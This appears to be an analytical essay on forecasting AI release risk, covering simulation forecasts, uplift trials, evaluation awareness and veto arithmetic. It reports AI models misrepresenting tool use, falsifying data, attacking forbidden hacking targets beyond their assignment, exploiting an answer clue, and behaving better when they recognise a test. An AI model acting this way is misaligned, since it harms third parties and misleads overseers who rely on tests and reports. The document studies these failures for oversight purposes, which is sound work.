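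The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was of how often a model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors arose because the simulated setting did not match the real one, for example in how tools behaved. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since corrected one suspected cause.

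Recent private records also produced more accurate forecasts than WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from OpenAI's own data were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat by a factor of 2.44. An outside expert without access to the private data could therefore learn something from a model that uses it.

But the method provides little information about rare catastrophic failures. If such a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. The 3/n rule applies to simulated conversations as well as to launches.

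### Incidents and human trials

Incidents can show experts what to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then designed a test with extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting target outside the assigned one. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never attacked it. A risk model can now include a measured rate for this behaviour, but someone first had to recognise that it was worth measuring.

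Trials with people can show whether a model with a high test score also helps people do real tasks. Astra scored 56% on a set of virology questions on which human experts averaged 22%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models, and both groups could use the internet. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completing the sequence.

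The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the language models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with a language model and 55.3% without one. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are inconsistent with language models turning novices into experts, but a substantial effect remains possible. The trial also tested systems from mid-2025, so it cannot show how much Astra would help.

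OpenAI placed Astra at the High level in biology as a precaution and says that further laboratory trials might lead it to reconsider.

Test scores become less informative when the tests are too easy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. In June 2026 METR gave three different values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust. It considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because few of them are that long. A risk model that used one of the three values would produce a probability that looked precise but depended on an unsettled choice about measurement.

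### When the system recognises the test

An AI system may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The tests will then show a rate of 0.1%, and both experts and statistical models that rely on this result will underestimate the true rate by a factor of ten. Running more tests of the same kind will increase confidence in the estimate without correcting it.

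Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. A system that can recognise a test when asked may not notice or act on it unprompted, so these figures show that error is possible, but not how large it is.

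Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra referred to a possible test in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much it reasoned. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

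OpenAI checked whether suspicion of being tested could explain Astra's better record in the simulated coding tasks. When it removed the tasks in which either system had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covers only suspicions that appeared in the systems' written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did.

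A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the test overstates the danger. The Institute does not yet know whether this is so, so nobody can reliably adjust the figure.

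The Institute's result still shows the value of a different test. OpenAI had seen no attacks on its own forbidden targets, while the Institute saw attacks in 12% of runs in another setting. A reviewer with only OpenAI's results might have concluded that Astra stayed within bounds during hacking tasks.

Automated judges are another shared weakness. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the same language model measured both the forecasts and the outcomes. If that model fails to recognise some kind of deception, both figures omit it and the forecast appears accurate.

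### Two checks and a veto

OpenAI now requires Astra-type systems to pass certain alignment tests before its staff can use them. A developer could similarly let either a risk model's result or the experts' judgement block a release. Whether this helps depends on the kinds of errors the model and the experts each make.

Suppose the two checks are independent, and each stops 80% of unsafe systems and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. If either check can block a release, a system gets through only when both pass it. That happens to 4% of unsafe systems (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of safe ones (0.9 × 0.9).

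| Arrangement | Unsafe systems stopped | Safe systems wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 80% | 10% |
| Two independent checks, either can block | 96% | 19% |
| Error correlation of 0.5, either can block | 88% | 14.5% |
| Two identical checks, either can block | 80% | 10% |
| Same misses, independent false alarms, either can block | 80% | 19% |
| Two independent checks, both must object | 64% | 1% |

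If 5% of proposed releases are unsafe, the second independent check stops 8 more unsafe systems per 1,000 proposals and about 86 more safe ones. The check is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe system is at least 11 times as bad as stopping a safe one. At a correlation of 0.5, it stops half as many extra systems of each kind, so the break-even ratio stays the same.

If the experts and the model miss the same unsafe systems but raise different false alarms, adding a second veto stops more safe systems and no more unsafe ones. This could happen with systems that behave well whenever they recognise a test, since they might fool both the experts and the model. Before adding a veto, a developer should therefore ask whether the new check would catch the unsafe systems that the old one misses.

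The second check should also be compared with a stricter version of the first. Suppose a check gives each system a danger score, and the scores of safe and unsafe systems follow bell curves of equal width. Lowering the limit until the single check stops 19% of safe systems raises the share of unsafe ones it stops from 80% to about 89%. Two independent checks with the same false-alarm rate do clearly better, stopping 96% of unsafe systems. At a correlation of 0.5, the second check adds very little, because the two checks together stop 88% of unsafe systems and one stricter check with the same false-alarm rate stops 86%.

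A veto also discards information because it reduces each score to a yes or no. Averaging the two independent checks' scores and setting one limit on the average can stop about 96% of unsafe systems while wrongly stopping only 10% of safe ones. Separate vetoes stop the same share of unsafe systems but nearly twice as many safe ones. Averaging is therefore attractive when both scores are reliable. A veto is still useful for a rare, decisive discovery that the scores were not designed to reflect, such as a working attack that disables the safeguards.

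### Recording, overriding and scoring

A developer could ask each expert to record probabilities before the group discusses a release or sees the risk model's estimates, and then combine all the estimates using a formula agreed beforehand. The questions should have answers that someone can check. One question might be whether a certain kind of misbehaviour will be at least 1.5 times as common as in the previous system.

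Recording release board members' estimates separately may not make them independent, because by the time the board meets, its members may have spent weeks reading the same test results and talking to each other. Including outside testers who have not seen the developer's conclusions would help more. A written probability of disaster could also become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives people a reason to write down low numbers. Keeping the estimates confidential reduces that pressure but prevents outsiders from challenging them.

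A second proposal would require anyone who overrides the model to give written reasons, so that others can check later whether the reasons were sound, as Meehl wanted. But this doesn't cover a developer who changes the rule instead of overriding it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that system's card, argues that Anthropic made its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons harder to cross and wrongly called the change a clarification. In Astra's card, OpenAI replaced two of its biology tests and explained why. One reason was that some versions of the system had found a clue to the answers in the name of a computer setting. Such changes can be improvements, but a log of overrides should include them, with the dates when the developer chose the new tests and first saw the results.

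Requiring people to give reasons may also silence those whose worries are hard to prove. Thiokol's engineers had incomplete evidence the evening before Challenger's launch, and managers treated the gaps as a reason to go ahead. When harm would be far worse than delay, it makes sense to require a full written case from anyone who wants to release a system against the model's warning, and much less from anyone who wants to pause the release.

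The third proposal is to score the forecasts after release. This is feasible much sooner for common misbehaviour than for rare disasters. At 20 questions per release, eight releases would give a developer the 150 answers that Tiwari and colleagues' method needs before it adjusts a forecast. The developer should compare each score with the score from assuming the previous system's rates, because Williams and colleagues' simulation looked much better without that comparison.

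Forecast results from one release are not independent, because a single difference between the simulated and real settings can make many forecasts wrong at once. Skill at predicting common misbehaviour may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. A record of released systems also lacks outcomes for systems that were withheld, just as a record of released defendants lacks outcomes for those who were detained. Nobody will learn, for example, what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Even a correct warning can look like a false alarm if the developer responds by adding a safeguard. Such a warning can be scored fairly only if the forecaster states which safeguards the forecast assumes and someone keeps testing the system without the new one.
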